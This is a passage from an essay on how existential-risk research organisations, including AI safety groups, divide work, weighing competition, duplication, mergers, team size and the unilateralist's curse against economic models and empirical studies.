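In the last row, the chemists compete for a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 20 use X-rays, each has about a 2.5% chance of the prize, while the first to switch to model-building has a 5.4% chance. Chemists keep switching until 14 are left on X-rays. So chemists who care only about the prize do much better than chemists who all want to use the best method, and nearly as well as the planner.

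The prize produces this result because people have to share it. Knowing what the others are doing isn't enough, because each new member makes the X-ray group more likely to succeed, so a chemist who simply wants to be on the winning side will still join it.

Competition for a prize may fail to spread researchers out when a method needs many people before it achieves much. Suppose there are 100 chemists and two methods. X-rays have a 50% chance of success and the other method has a 30% chance, but each needs 30 people to reach its full chance, and the first few people add little. Any split that gives both methods at least 30 people has an 80% chance of success. But if everyone starts on X-rays, each chemist has a 0.5% chance of the prize, and anyone who switches alone has only a 0.1% chance. So nobody switches, and the overall chance of success stays at 50%.

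Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director whose staff change methods when the director does. In this example, six people who move together would each improve their chances, and others would then follow. This is some reason to be wary of very small organisations, since a group of two couldn't get the second method started. But a group of six out of 100 could, so it is a weak argument for having only one organisation.

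Stubborn people can also keep a method from being abandoned. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks their persistence was good for geology, whether or not it was reasonable of du Toit.

### Rewarding only the first discoverer

Michael Strevens developed this approach in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first, even if someone else was about to make it too. Strevens argues that this rule divides people efficiently between research programmes when repeating a discovery is worth little to society. Someone who joins a weaker programme risks getting no credit because the stronger one may finish first. More people therefore join the stronger programme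 than would if every success were rewarded, though some still join the weaker one.

*Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) gives an example that lets us work out how much the reward matters. In it, 100 scientists are divided between two programmes. The stronger programme succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) if n people join it, and the weaker one with probability m/(m + 50) if m people do. The best split is 70 people in the stronger programme and 30 in the weaker one.

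Suppose each scientist earns what they add to their programme's expected reward. If every success earns a reward, about 39 people join the stronger programme. If only the first success earns one, and either programme is equally likely to be first when both succeed, about 43 join. Rewarding only the first success produces the ideal split only if the stronger programme would be first in about 92% of the cases where both succeed. But the chance of at least one success is 91% with 39 people on the stronger programme and 92% with 70, so even a large error in the split does little harm here.

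Rubin and Schneider's own objection is that the first discoverer doesn't always get the credit. They simulated a community of 100 scientists in which news of a discovery travels through personal contacts. One social group had better connections because it had entered the field earlier. When a member of each group made the same discovery at the same time, the member of the older group won the credit 42% of the time, lost it 17% of the time and tied otherwise, even though all the scientists were equally able. The scientists then chose programmes partly by where people like them had recently received credit, and the community quickly moved away from the best split between programmes. Something similar could happen in existential-risk work if funders rely on personal recommendations.

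Strevens and Kitcher also assume that people know how many others are working on each project. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested this assumption with 500 simulated scientists and two projects that were equally valuable but not equally easy. They scattered the scientists over a surface where distance represents difficulty of communication. A range of about 24 units let everyone see everyone else, and the scientists then divided themselves well between the projects. With a range of 12 units or less, most chose the easier project, and with less than 7 units nobody chose the harder one.

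Someone who can see only a few colleagues thinks almost no one is working on the easy project, and so overestimates how much one more person would add. Muldoon and Weisberg considered letting scientists estimate the rest of the field from the people they know, but doubted this would help, since people mostly know others who do similar work and seldom know how big their field is.

Disagreement about how easy the projects were caused smaller errors. In most of the tests with 500 scientists, it led between 1% and 12% of them to choose the wrong project, always the easier one. With 50 scientists, about 17% wrongly chose the harder project instead, even when they disagreed only slightly.

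AI safety should suffer less from this problem than a large science does, because it is still a small field and most of its organisations appear on public lists. But a newcomer can't tell from a list that describes a group as working on "interpretability" which experiments the group is about to run, and AI companies may not announce all their internal work. A shared, up-to-date register of projects would probably be cheap compared with a merger.

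### Crowding into the best problems

Economists are often less optimistic about competition. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, examine a market in which only the winner of a race gets paid, and receives the discovery's full value to society. They show that competitors then make too many discoveries and too often duplicate one another's. Part of what each team hopes to win is a prize that another team would otherwise have won, which is a gain for the team but not for society.

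For example, suppose ten teams can choose among three problems worth $60 million, $30 million and $10 million, and many others worth $9 million each. One team is enough to solve any problem, and extra teams only split the reward equally with it. If six teams take the first problem, three the second and one the third, each earns $10 million. None of them will move to a $9 million problem, so the ten teams produce $100 million in total. If the seven unnecessary teams each took a different $9 million problem, the total would be $163 million.

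*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) finds a similar loss in a model where new problems keep arriving. Competitors put too many resources into the problems with the highest returns and tackle them too soon. In total, they produce no more value than if they all worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves. The same is true of the ten teams, who together produce ten times $10 million.

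In *The Direction of Innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) identify two reasons why firms choose the wrong projects. They race towards easy ones, and they neglect inventions whose benefits would mostly go to others. Safety research may have both problems if a quick paper brings its authors more credit than slow work that helps everybody else.

However, more competition doesn't always mean more duplication. According to the model in *The road not taken*, an article in the RAND Journal of Economics, more intense competition between existing firms increases the variety of research projects and reduces duplication, while a merger reduces both. The model also shows that there can be too much or too little of either, depending on the market. So merging two safety organisations to avoid duplication would probably reduce variety too, and whether the merger helps depends on which effect is larger.

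### What grants reward

These results conflict with Kitcher's less than they seem to, because the economists mostly compare competition with the best possible arrangement, while Kitcher's main contrast is with people who ignore crowding. His prize-seekers do much better than those people but slightly worse than a planner, since 14 of them use X-rays when 11 would be best. The economists focus on this kind of excess.

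Whether independent groups spread out or duplicate each other depends on how much a group's reward falls when others do the same work. If it doesn't fall at all, every group may choose the most promising approach. If groups share a fixed prize, they spread out, but often not enough. If each group's reward equals what it adds to the chance of success, selfish groups can make the same choices a central planner would, at least when no approach needs a critical mass.

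Grant-funded non-profits don't clearly meet any of these conditions. Their funders pay in advance, and nobody can award a prize to the group that prevented a catastrophe, because nobody will know which one did. Crowding reduces a group's income only if its funders value the tenth group in an area less than the first. Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders have to notice for themselves that two applicants do the same thing. A grantmaker who judges each proposal separately may fund ten good proposals for the same idea.

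This makes the funder more important than the models suggest. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues that institutions inside and outside science also help to divide up the work, so an invisible hand isn't the only mechanism. A funder can ask for proposals on a neglected approach, which is much easier than designing a prize. It can also cause crowding if applicants all try to match what they think it prefers.

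Many people who work on existential risk say they don't care who solves the problem. Kitcher discusses scientists like this, who will work on a theory they consider inferior if it helps the whole community. Such people can spread out without the incentive of a prize, but they need to know what others are doing, and some of them have to spend years on an approach they expect to fail, which is hard for someone who needs publications to get their next job. The field's ideals probably reduce crowding, but it would be unwise to rely on them alone.

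### Useful replication and wasteful duplication

The arguments so far treat a second team on the same problem as a waste, or at best as a slightly better chance of success. That is reasonable for Kitcher's molecule, because he assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, but most research results are harder to verify. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that Kitcher and Strevens rely on strong assumptions about how well findings replicate. If only the first discoverer gets credit, few people will want to check whether the discovery is real.

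Suppose 30% of proposed safety methods work. A test gives a positive result for 80% of the methods that work and for 20% of those that don't. After one positive result, there is a 63% chance that the method works. If a second team also gets a positive result, the chance rises to 87%, and a third brings it to 96%. The second test is valuable to anyone deciding whether to use the method on a dangerous system, but a tenth would add almost nothing.

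These figures assume that the tests fail independently. If the second team uses the same model, data and scoring program, it may repeat the first team's mistake. A good replication therefore tests the same question but changes whatever could have caused an error in the original. Teams in different organisations are more likely to differ in these ways, though a single organisation can arrange this too. An outside team may also be more willing to publish an embarrassing result.

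Duplication is wasteful when the second result wouldn't change what anyone does, or when the second team would have chosen other work if it had known about the first. Much of this waste is hard to see because it involves failures. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) studies firms that benefit when their competitors go in the wrong direction. These firms don't reveal their dead ends, so others spend time and money rediscovering them.

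A non-profit gains nothing when another safety group wastes a year, so it has less reason than a company to be secretive. But writing up a failure takes time, and a group may not want its funder to read about it. At the end of each grant, funders could pay for a short account of what didn't work. This would prevent some duplication without putting anyone in charge.

### More entrants in software contests

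Even deliberate duplication can help when nobody knows how good the best solution might be. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani studied 9,661 programming contests on the website TopCoder. Adding competitors made everyone try less hard, since each had a smaller chance of winning, but it also made it more likely that someone would find an exceptional solution.

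Adding competitors discouraged the others but raised the chance that someone would find an exceptional solution. On problems with a fairly predictable solution, the loss of effort mattered more. On uncertain problems, which drew on several areas of knowledge, the others were discouraged less and the better chance of an exceptional solution mattered more, so extra competitors improved the best result.

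An invented example shows why uncertainty makes this difference. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and going from 10 entrants to 20 lowers everyone's average score by 3 points. If scores typically vary by 20 points around the average (the standard deviation), the extra entrants raise the expected best score by 6.6 points before that drop, for a net gain of 3.6. If scores vary by only 3 points, the extra entrants raise it by 1 point, for a net loss of 2.

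Work on existential risk looks more like the uncertain problems, which favours several attempts even at the same approach. However, TopCoder can score the entries and use the best one, while nobody can reliably score methods for controlling an AI that doesn't exist yet. Having 20 proposals is worth much less if judges can't recognise the best one. The contests also drew on people willing to compete for a prize, whereas each new safety organisation needs salaries and experienced managers, who are scarce.

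### How much groups should share

Having more information about other groups helps people avoid each other's dead ends and notice when a project is crowded. But if everyone hears about every result, they may all give up on a good idea at the same time.

Stomach ulcers are the standard example of researchers giving up on a correct idea too early. In the 1950s, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers lost interest in the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) uses this case to introduce a model of how such mistakes happen.

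In the model, each scientist uses whichever of two methods currently looks better. Scientists then update their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues they communicate with. A method that everyone abandons produces no more data, so nobody can discover that they were wrong to abandon it.

As a simplified example, suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one is known to cure 50%. Four clinics each try the new treatment on ten patients, and a clinic gives it up if fewer than half of them recover.

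| | Each clinic sees only its own results | The clinics pool their results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given clinic gives up the better treatment | 17% | 7% |
| Chance that all four clinics give it up | less than 0.1% | 7% |

When clinics pool their results, each is more likely to be right, but if one is wrong, they all are. If they don't pool, at least one clinic will almost certainly continue with the better treatment and can convince the others later. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better method.

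He found that strong initial beliefs can have the same effect as poor communication, because stubborn scientists keep testing an unpopular method after a few bad results. But if stubborn scientists also rarely talk to each other, they may keep disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the matter.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) objects that this advantage is fragile. They ran the model with a wider range of values and found that less communication helped only when learning was difficult, because there were few scientists, they collected little data at a time, or the two methods were almost equally good. In easier cases, it mainly slowed learning. If each clinic had 100 patients instead of ten, for instance, the chance that pooled results would mislead them all would be less than 0.01%.

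Research on existential risk may often fall in the difficult range. Some of its topics, such as mirror life, have very few researchers, and each experiment gives limited information about future systems. But the model depends on the assumption that people who persist with the better method will eventually get results showing it is better. If an approach can't produce such results before a catastrophe, keeping a few researchers isolated won't correct anyone's mistake, although it may preserve a useful alternative.

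### Simulated and real problem-solvers

*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) reaches a conclusion similar to Zollman's using a different kind of problem. In its model, 100 simulated people search for a good combination of 20 yes-or-no choices. There are about a million combinations, and the value of each choice depends on several of the others. A good combination may therefore be hard to improve by changing one choice, even when a much better combination exists.

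In each round, a simulated person looked at their contacts' solutions and copied the best one if it was better than their own. Otherwise, they tried changing one choice and kept the change if it helped. When everyone was connected to everyone else, good solutions spread fast and the group did better at first. In the long run, networks that spread solutions more slowly did better because people explored more before they all copied the same solution. Fast communication didn't have this drawback on simple problems, where each improvement leads towards the best solution.

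Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, tested the idea on real people and found the opposite. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched a map for oil over 15 rounds. Each player could see where three others had drilled and how much they had found. The map had a narrow peak that was easy to miss, which should have favoured slow communication. But groups earned more in networks where news could reach everyone in fewer steps.

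Mason and Watts explain this by how people decided when to copy and when to explore. The simulated people followed a fixed rule, but the real players' choices depended on their network and on how good the known solutions were. Players who shared solutions also did better than those working alone, because good locations could spread through the group.

The experiment is better evidence about how people behave, but it lasted only 15 rounds and used a game that gave every attempt an immediate, accurate score. Researchers who work on an approach for years can't tell so easily when to stop, and their careers and funders push them towards popular approaches. Even so, the result is a good reason not to recommend secrecy because of a simulation, and it would be a mistake to hide a useful safety result because of Zollman's model.

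A more sensible response is to share results without letting everyone act on them in the same way. A funder could promise a team three years of support even if early results elsewhere look bad. A group that doesn't follow the crowd can turn out to be right. While many Western physicists pursued the bootstrap model of particles, a fairly isolated Soviet group kept working on gauge fields, which later became part of the standard theory. But we can't infer from one success how many isolated groups wasted their time.

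### How varied AI safety work is

There is no good measure of how much AI safety organisations duplicate each other. The best evidence on what people in the field believe comes from interviews. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more disagreement than an outsider might expect. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a larger version of existing language models, while four expected something quite different. Seven to some degree accepted the common story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or the gradual loss of human control.

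McLean looked for a range of opinions, so his sample may overstate how much the field disagrees. On the other hand, it included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, which has distinctive and very pessimistic views. When he asked about the field's mistakes, the experts often named insularity and too little independent thought. They may well disagree with each other and still be right that newcomers defer too much.

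Different beliefs don't necessarily lead to different work. McLean's experts were most excited about interpretability, tests of a model's behaviour from the outside, and governance research. Someone who fears a sudden takeover and someone who fears gradual decline might both study interpretability. Consistent with this, most of the newest technical groups on the 2025 list joined an existing line of work. Someone would have to compare the groups' experiments to tell whether they crowded into fashionable subjects or whether those subjects were large enough for all of them.

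*Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (Leicht, 2025) argues that most AI safety policy groups hold similar views, comment on the same broad range of issues and work in the same way. A typical group does some research, publicises it, presents expert opinion and lobbies policymakers. Leicht attributes this similarity to the field's history, in which a few funders and training routes supported groups that copied each other's successful methods. He thinks this was a sensible way to start but no longer suits a subject that has become politically important.

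The main drawback Leicht sees is shared political risk. When some groups campaigned hard for SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024, the backlash hit most safety organisations. He believes a group could take bolder positions if outsiders didn't treat all the others as its allies. One might work with trade unions on lost jobs, for example, while another appealed to conservatives who care about national security. He points out that when Extinction Rebellion's protests annoy people, climate groups with a clearly different focus escape some of the anger.

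Leicht writes from his experience of policy work and doesn't count the groups' positions or methods. He allows that the groups may disagree more in private than outsiders notice. That wouldn't help much, since a senator who believes ten groups are really one will treat them as one. His examples are persuasive about the political danger, but they don't show that the groups' research overlaps.

A single actor can't easily copy this benefit of separate organisations. It could create left-wing and right-wing divisions, but few politicians would believe they were independent. Leicht insists that the differences have to be real and that groups should sometimes disagree in public. A shared funder would make this harder, although he thinks openly partisan or specialised groups could find money outside the usual sources.

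## Focus, specialisation and the cost of coordination

A single actor might be able to run its divisions as if they were independent, even if it couldn't convince a senator that they are. The planner's argument for centralisation relies on the actor setting up several teams, leaving them alone, and stepping in only when that helps. Economists have argued about this idea since the 1980s, because if it worked for companies, it would be hard to explain why there is more than one company.

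### The promise to leave teams alone

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the economist Oliver Williamson asked why firms don't keep growing by buying other firms. *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle* (Crémer, 2010) gives a simple version of the puzzle. Suppose the owner of a firm buys one of its suppliers and tells both managers to carry on as before. The merged firm should do at least as well as the two separate ones, and slightly better if they share something such as a car park. The owner could then gain a little more by buying another supplier, and another. Real firms stop long before they own everything, so something in the argument must be wrong.

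Williamson answers that an owner can't make a binding promise to interfere only when it helps both the owner and the division's manager, because no court would enforce it. The manager knows this, and knows that the owner may keep the gains from any improvement. So the manager has less reason to look for new ideas, maintain the equipment or gather information. The owner has to rely on supervision instead, and can supervise only so much.

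Later economists worked out how this might happen. In Michael Riordan's version, the owner promises a division's manager a large bonus for exceptional results. But the owner also controls the accounts, and after a very good year can avoid paying the bonus by making the results look ordinary. The owner can't do this to an independent supplier, which keeps its own books. In Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's version, how much each side invests beforehand depends partly on who would control the equipment if they fell out. Crémer points out that in all these models the owner keeps making decisions after the agreement. A merged firm can copy the agreement between two separate firms, but the owner will behave differently under it.

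The same thing can happen in research, even if the director means well. In an invented example, a team can choose between a three-year project worth 10, or nothing if interrupted, and a series of short papers worth 5 in total. The director promises to reassign the team only in a real emergency, which comes up in 10% of years. If the team believed this, it would expect a 73% chance of finishing the long project, making it worth 7.3 on average. But apparent emergencies come up in 25% of years, and the team expects the director to reassign it every time. This lowers its expected chance of finishing to 42% and the project's average value to 4.2, so the team writes the short papers, even if the director would never have interrupted it.

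Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, prefers an argument from Ludwig von Mises to Williamson's explanation. Mises thought that planners can't calculate what anything is worth without market prices. On this view, a firm that owned everything couldn't value its own activities, because it would have no outside prices to compare them with. This argument is less helpful here, because work on existential risk has no such prices however it is organised. The nearest substitute is another funder's opinion.

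In one well-known case, Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, tried a very flat organisation that left decisions largely to employees. According to *More on Selective Intervention*, managers' interventions made this difficult to sustain. One company can't show that this always happens, and universities are a partial counterexample. Tenure is a promise not to dismiss professors for choosing an unpopular subject, and large universities have kept that promise for a long time, partly because it is in the contract.

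Some of Williamson's argument doesn't apply to charities. The founder of a small company keeps the profit from a good idea and can lose it in a merger, but a charity founder has no profit to lose. Charity founders do care about choosing their own direction, though, and a merger takes that away.

Legal independence doesn't solve the problem either. A separate institute funded by one-year grants from a single funder has no firmer promise of funding than a division has from its director. A five-year grant already in the bank is a much stronger guarantee than either. A parent body could give a division the same guarantee, but then, as with the merged charities discussed earlier, it could no longer move the money.

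### A reason to stay narrow

Even a director who never interferes may discourage people by having many options. *Benefits of Narrow Business Strategies* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1994) presents two models of firms that do better by sticking to a few activities and turning down others that look profitable. A narrow strategy gives employees a reason to search for improvements, because they can trust the firm to use good ideas in its main line of work.

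In this example, which uses invented numbers, an engineer could design a better seal for a respirator. The effort is worthwhile to the engineer only if the expected reward is above 3. If the institute develops the design, the engineer gets a reward of 5 in credit and promotion. An institute that makes only respirators develops 80% of the good designs it gets, so the expected reward is 4 and the engineer does the work. An institute that also makes vaccines may decide to spend its development money on a vaccine instead, which lowers the chance to 50%. The expected reward is then only 2.5, so the engineer doesn't do the work. If the vaccine scientists reason in the same way, neither group produces ideas, and the institute gains nothing from being able to choose between them.

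It would help if the institute could promise staff a reward for good ideas that it doesn't use, but Rotemberg and Saloner assume that it can't write such a contract. That seems realistic, since nobody could specify in advance what counts as a good idea, and staff could collect the reward for bad ones.

These conclusions come from models rather than data, and people who work on existential risk may be less discouraged than the engineer, since many of them would be glad to see a better idea win. Even so, few people enjoy spending two years on a project that their employer then shelves, and a specialised institute can promise not to drop its work on respirators in favour of vaccines. The drawback is that if respirators turn out to be the wrong approach, everyone at the institute still has a good reason to keep improving them.

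### Why separate bodies don't simply sign contracts

The argument so far seems to favour small, specialised organisations. But *Theories of Firm and Market Organization* (Tadelis and Williamson, 2011) recounts that the economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why organisations exist at all, if people can coordinate production by buying from and selling to each other. Four small institutes could hire the same accountant, rent each other's laboratories and pay each other to check results. The set-up costs that counted against separate organisations in the earlier model would then largely disappear.

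*Diversification, Industry Structure, and Firm Strategy* (2009) applies this to companies that could share a factory or some other input. If they don't sign a contract to share it, writing and enforcing the contract must cost more than sharing would save. Coase thought a firm takes on more activities until running the next one in-house would cost as much as it saves. He gave little guidance on measuring either amount, and critics complained that "transaction costs" could explain any arrangement after the fact.

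Williamson and others tried to identify when contracts work badly. Crémer teaches this with an old example of two oil wells. One is in the desert and sends its oil through a pipeline to a refinery, while the other is on the coast and loads its oil onto ships. If the owner of the coastal well quarrels with a shipping company, both can find other partners. But the pipeline is useless without the desert well and the refinery, so separate owners could demand better terms by threatening to withdraw. It therefore makes sense for one company to own all three.

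Coordinating work across organisations can be expensive, as Boeing found with its Dreamliner aircraft. It paid an outside company, Vought, to design and make the fuselage. After many delays, Boeing took over the work in 2009 to coordinate production better, and it delivered the first aircraft about three years late.

Drug companies seem to decide whether to outsource work based on how much judgement it needs. Azoulay, in *Acquiring Knowledge Within and Across Firm Boundaries*, studied clinical trials run by 53 of them and found that they were more likely to give trials that depended on knowledge to their own teams, and trials that mainly involved collecting data to contractors.

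If the same is true of safety research, a small group can buy accounting, computing or a standard set of tests from someone else without losing much. It will have more trouble buying exploratory research, because it doesn't yet know what to ask for.

Knowledge is also awkward to trade. Coase imagined a system in which people bought all advice and knowledge as they needed it, and Williamson objected that this ignored how easily people can cheat when they exchange information. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay afterwards. The problem is worse in biosecurity, because a description of a weakness in our defences that is detailed enough for a contractor to quote a price may also be detailed enough for someone to misuse. This is one of the better reasons for keeping some biosecurity work within one organisation.

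For most other work, contracting is probably easier among charities than among companies. Two charities with the same funder have less reason to exploit each other's dependence to get better terms, and the funder can pay for a shared service itself.

### Who gives up on a weak project

Gooen complained that failing projects linger in small organisations, but he had no figures. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) provides some for drug companies. It followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing on patients between about 1990 and 2002. It compared established companies with young ones, which had revenues of $30 million or less and usually only one or two drugs in development. Phase I trials mainly check whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials also look for signs that it works, and Phase III trials can involve thousands of patients.

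| Type of company | Drugs in Phase I | Began Phase II within two years | Of these, began Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Young, with less than $30 million in cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Young, with more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

Taken together, the young companies moved 61% of their drugs into Phase II within two years, compared with 45% for the established companies, but their results were then worse. On average, tumours shrank in about 6% of patients in the young companies' Phase II trials and 12% in the established companies' trials. Of the drugs that moved into Phase II quickly, regulators eventually approved 8.5% of the young companies' and 28.6% of the established companies'.

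Guedj and Scharfstein think this happened because the managers of a young company may lose their jobs, or at least the value of what they know, if they abandon their only drug, while managers in a large company can move on to the next candidate. The young companies with the most cash, which could continue longest without persuading an investor, had by far the worst record.

The data don't fit well with another explanation they considered, that the young companies were taking bigger risks for bigger rewards. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and allowing for market size made little difference. The few drugs the young companies launched averaged $12.7 million in first-year sales, against $99.7 million for the established companies' drugs. Partnering with a large company didn't make the young companies more selective either.

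However, reluctance to stop can't fully explain the young companies' results. On this timetable, 8% of their original drugs reached Phase III, compared with 16% of the established companies'. If both groups had started with equally good drugs and tested them equally well, the young companies, which gave up less often, should have had at least as large a share reach Phase III. They probably also had weaker drugs, less experience of running trials, or too little money for Phase III, which cost an average of $86 million. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which covers more than 3,000 drug projects, warns that comparisons between established drug companies and biotech firms are difficult because companies choose which drugs to test, partly for commercial reasons.

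Gooen saw the same motive in charities with a single mission. A drug company eventually gets a Phase II result, but people who work on existential risk may never get such a clear answer. The problem is probably worse in their field, though this is a guess based on a different industry.

The finding about cash complicates the case for longer grants. Secure funding for several years lets a team finish slow work, but also lets it continue unproductive work. A funder could reduce this problem by promising a year's pay to leaders who decide to close their own project. If an organisation costs $2 million a year and its leaders' pay comes to $600,000 of that, the promise saves money if it brings closure forward by about four months or more.

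Large organisations seem more willing to stop projects, but that helps only if they stop the right ones. A director who can't tell which approach is weak may close the one that looks strangest. The stubbornness that wasted money in these drug trials also kept some researchers working on continental drift when most geologists rejected the idea.

### Who closes a promising one

Managers who can easily end a project may also end a good one because it is inconvenient. Questcor, a drug company, sold the only product of its kind in the United States for a rare form of epilepsy in infants. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor but didn't develop it.

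*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looked for this pattern in 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies started between 1989 and 2010. About 22% of the projects changed owners when another company bought the one that had started them. In nearly a quarter of these cases, the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way. The study checked each project year by year, before and after the purchase, for signs that someone was still working on it.

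After a purchase, projects that overlapped with the buyer's own were 23.4% less likely to show activity in a given year than other purchased projects, a fall from roughly 17.5% to 13.4%. Most of the difference came from projects that stopped at once and never restarted. Before the purchase, the two groups had developed at about the same rate.

The fall was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs and among buyers whose own patents still had a long time to run, which are the buyers with the most to lose from a new rival. If the explanation were only that a company with a similar drug is good at spotting a bad one, the amount of competition it faces shouldn't matter. The purchases also clustered just below the price at which companies had to notify the competition authorities. The buyers didn't seem to want the inventors either, since only 22% of them ended up working for the buyer.

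Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were of this kind, or about 46 to 63 a year. Without them, the industry would develop over 4% more projects. But preventing them might not be a pure gain, because the hope of selling to a large company encourages people to start small ones.

A charity has no monopoly profits to protect, so it lacks the main motive. But it may still have a reason to suppress a team's work if the results make the well-known programme that brings in most of its donations look pointless. The effect could be smaller than in the drug industry, or larger because no regulator is watching, and we can't determine which from these data. The data apply more directly to AI companies, which do have profits to protect and might buy a firm whose safety tests embarrass them.

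The result also complicates the planner's promise to remove duplication. A planner should sometimes close one of two similar projects, and closing one of ten similar teams loses little. But the drug companies mostly closed overlapping projects where there were few alternatives, which is where another attempt was probably worth most. Anyone judging a merger of two safety groups could ask how many other groups would be doing the same work afterwards.

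### Joint projects between universities

Separate organisations avoid some of these problems but have more trouble working together. *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) studied 491 research projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects did better at producing knowledge, making tools and training students when the researchers divided up the tasks clearly and passed on what they knew. In projects with more universities, researchers did less of this and produced less.

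Their earlier study of 62 projects suggests that working across institutions caused more trouble than working across disciplines. According to the summary in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, projects that combined more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, while projects with lead researchers at more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer. Bringing the researchers together in person helped only slightly.

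Coordinating more groups takes more work, partly because the number of links between them grows faster than the number of groups. If every group in a project has to keep in touch with every other, four groups have six links to maintain and ten groups have 45. If one of the ten acts as coordinator, nine links are enough, but everything then depends on that group.

Universities don't join projects at random, and projects that need several universities may be harder to begin with. The researchers in the smaller study also reported their own outcomes. Still, these results probably apply to existential-risk charities better than the drug studies do, because academics don't work for profit either. But an academic project can count as a success by training many students and publishing many papers, without making a catastrophe any less likely.

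The studies compare joint projects only with other joint projects, so they are not evidence against having four institutes that each pursue their own approach. A single organisation has its clearest advantage where one approach depends on another, for example when the designers of a rapid vaccine need the right data from a detection system within days.

### Small teams and new ideas

Large groups also tend to produce a different kind of work from small ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams more often took their field in a new direction, while large teams more often built on existing ideas.

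The study measured this with citations. AcaWiki's *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* gives the formula for a paper's disruption score:

D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

- n₁ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references.
- n₂ is the number that cite both the paper and its references.
- n₃ is the number that cite its references but not the paper.

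The disruption score, D, is 1 if all later works cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 if they all cite both. If 40 later works cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 50 cite only its references, D is (40 − 10) / 100 = 0.30.

Critics have since objected that the score depends too much on the list of references. If the same paper also cites a famous textbook, and this adds 900 works of the third kind, its score drops from 0.30 to 0.03, although the paper's own ideas haven't changed. A paper whose references are missing from the database gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. If large teams tend to write longer reference lists, they will look less disruptive for that reason alone. The formula doesn't separate this effect from a real difference in their work, so the result is suggestive at best. People also choose the size of their team to suit the task, and some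 tasks, such as building a particle accelerator, need a large team.

In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, James Evans nevertheless advised funders to behave like venture capitalists and support many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail. John Walsh, a sociologist of science, suggested a reason in The Conversation: a small team has less to lose by taking a chance, because less money and fewer careers depend on it.

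But the difference already appears between teams of one and teams of ten, and a laboratory with 500 staff can have a hundred teams of five. The study therefore supports small teams much more than it supports small organisations. Whether a team of five inside a large laboratory will take the same chances as five people on their own depends on how far they trust the director to leave them alone.

Some of the work needs development rather than disruption. A small group could come up with the idea of stockpiling reusable respirators, but a large organisation is likely to be better at making hundreds of millions of them, testing them and getting them to hospital staff in the first weeks of a pandemic.

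## When one organisation's mistake harms everyone

An organisation that publishes instructions for making a deadly pathogen harms everyone, and nobody else can take the instructions back. Each additional independent organisation is another chance for a mistake like this, even if all of them mean well. Some other mistakes, such as making too few respirators, waste money but don't stop everyone else from carrying on.

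### How the unilateralist's curse works

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem and gave a simple model of it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each actor estimates an act's net benefit, and the estimate may be too high or too low. The act goes ahead if even one estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic actor decides. The highest of several estimates is usually too high, even when their average is about right.

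In the model, each estimate is the true value V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x, an actor mistakes a harmful act for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of N actors makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each actor has a 16% chance of being wrong. The chance that somebody goes ahead is 29% with two actors, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

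Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting. The danger is much smaller when an act is clearly terrible. At a true value of −2, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead is 11%, and at −3 it is less than 1%. But this assumes that the actors' errors don't grow with the harm, which may not be true of an untested technology.

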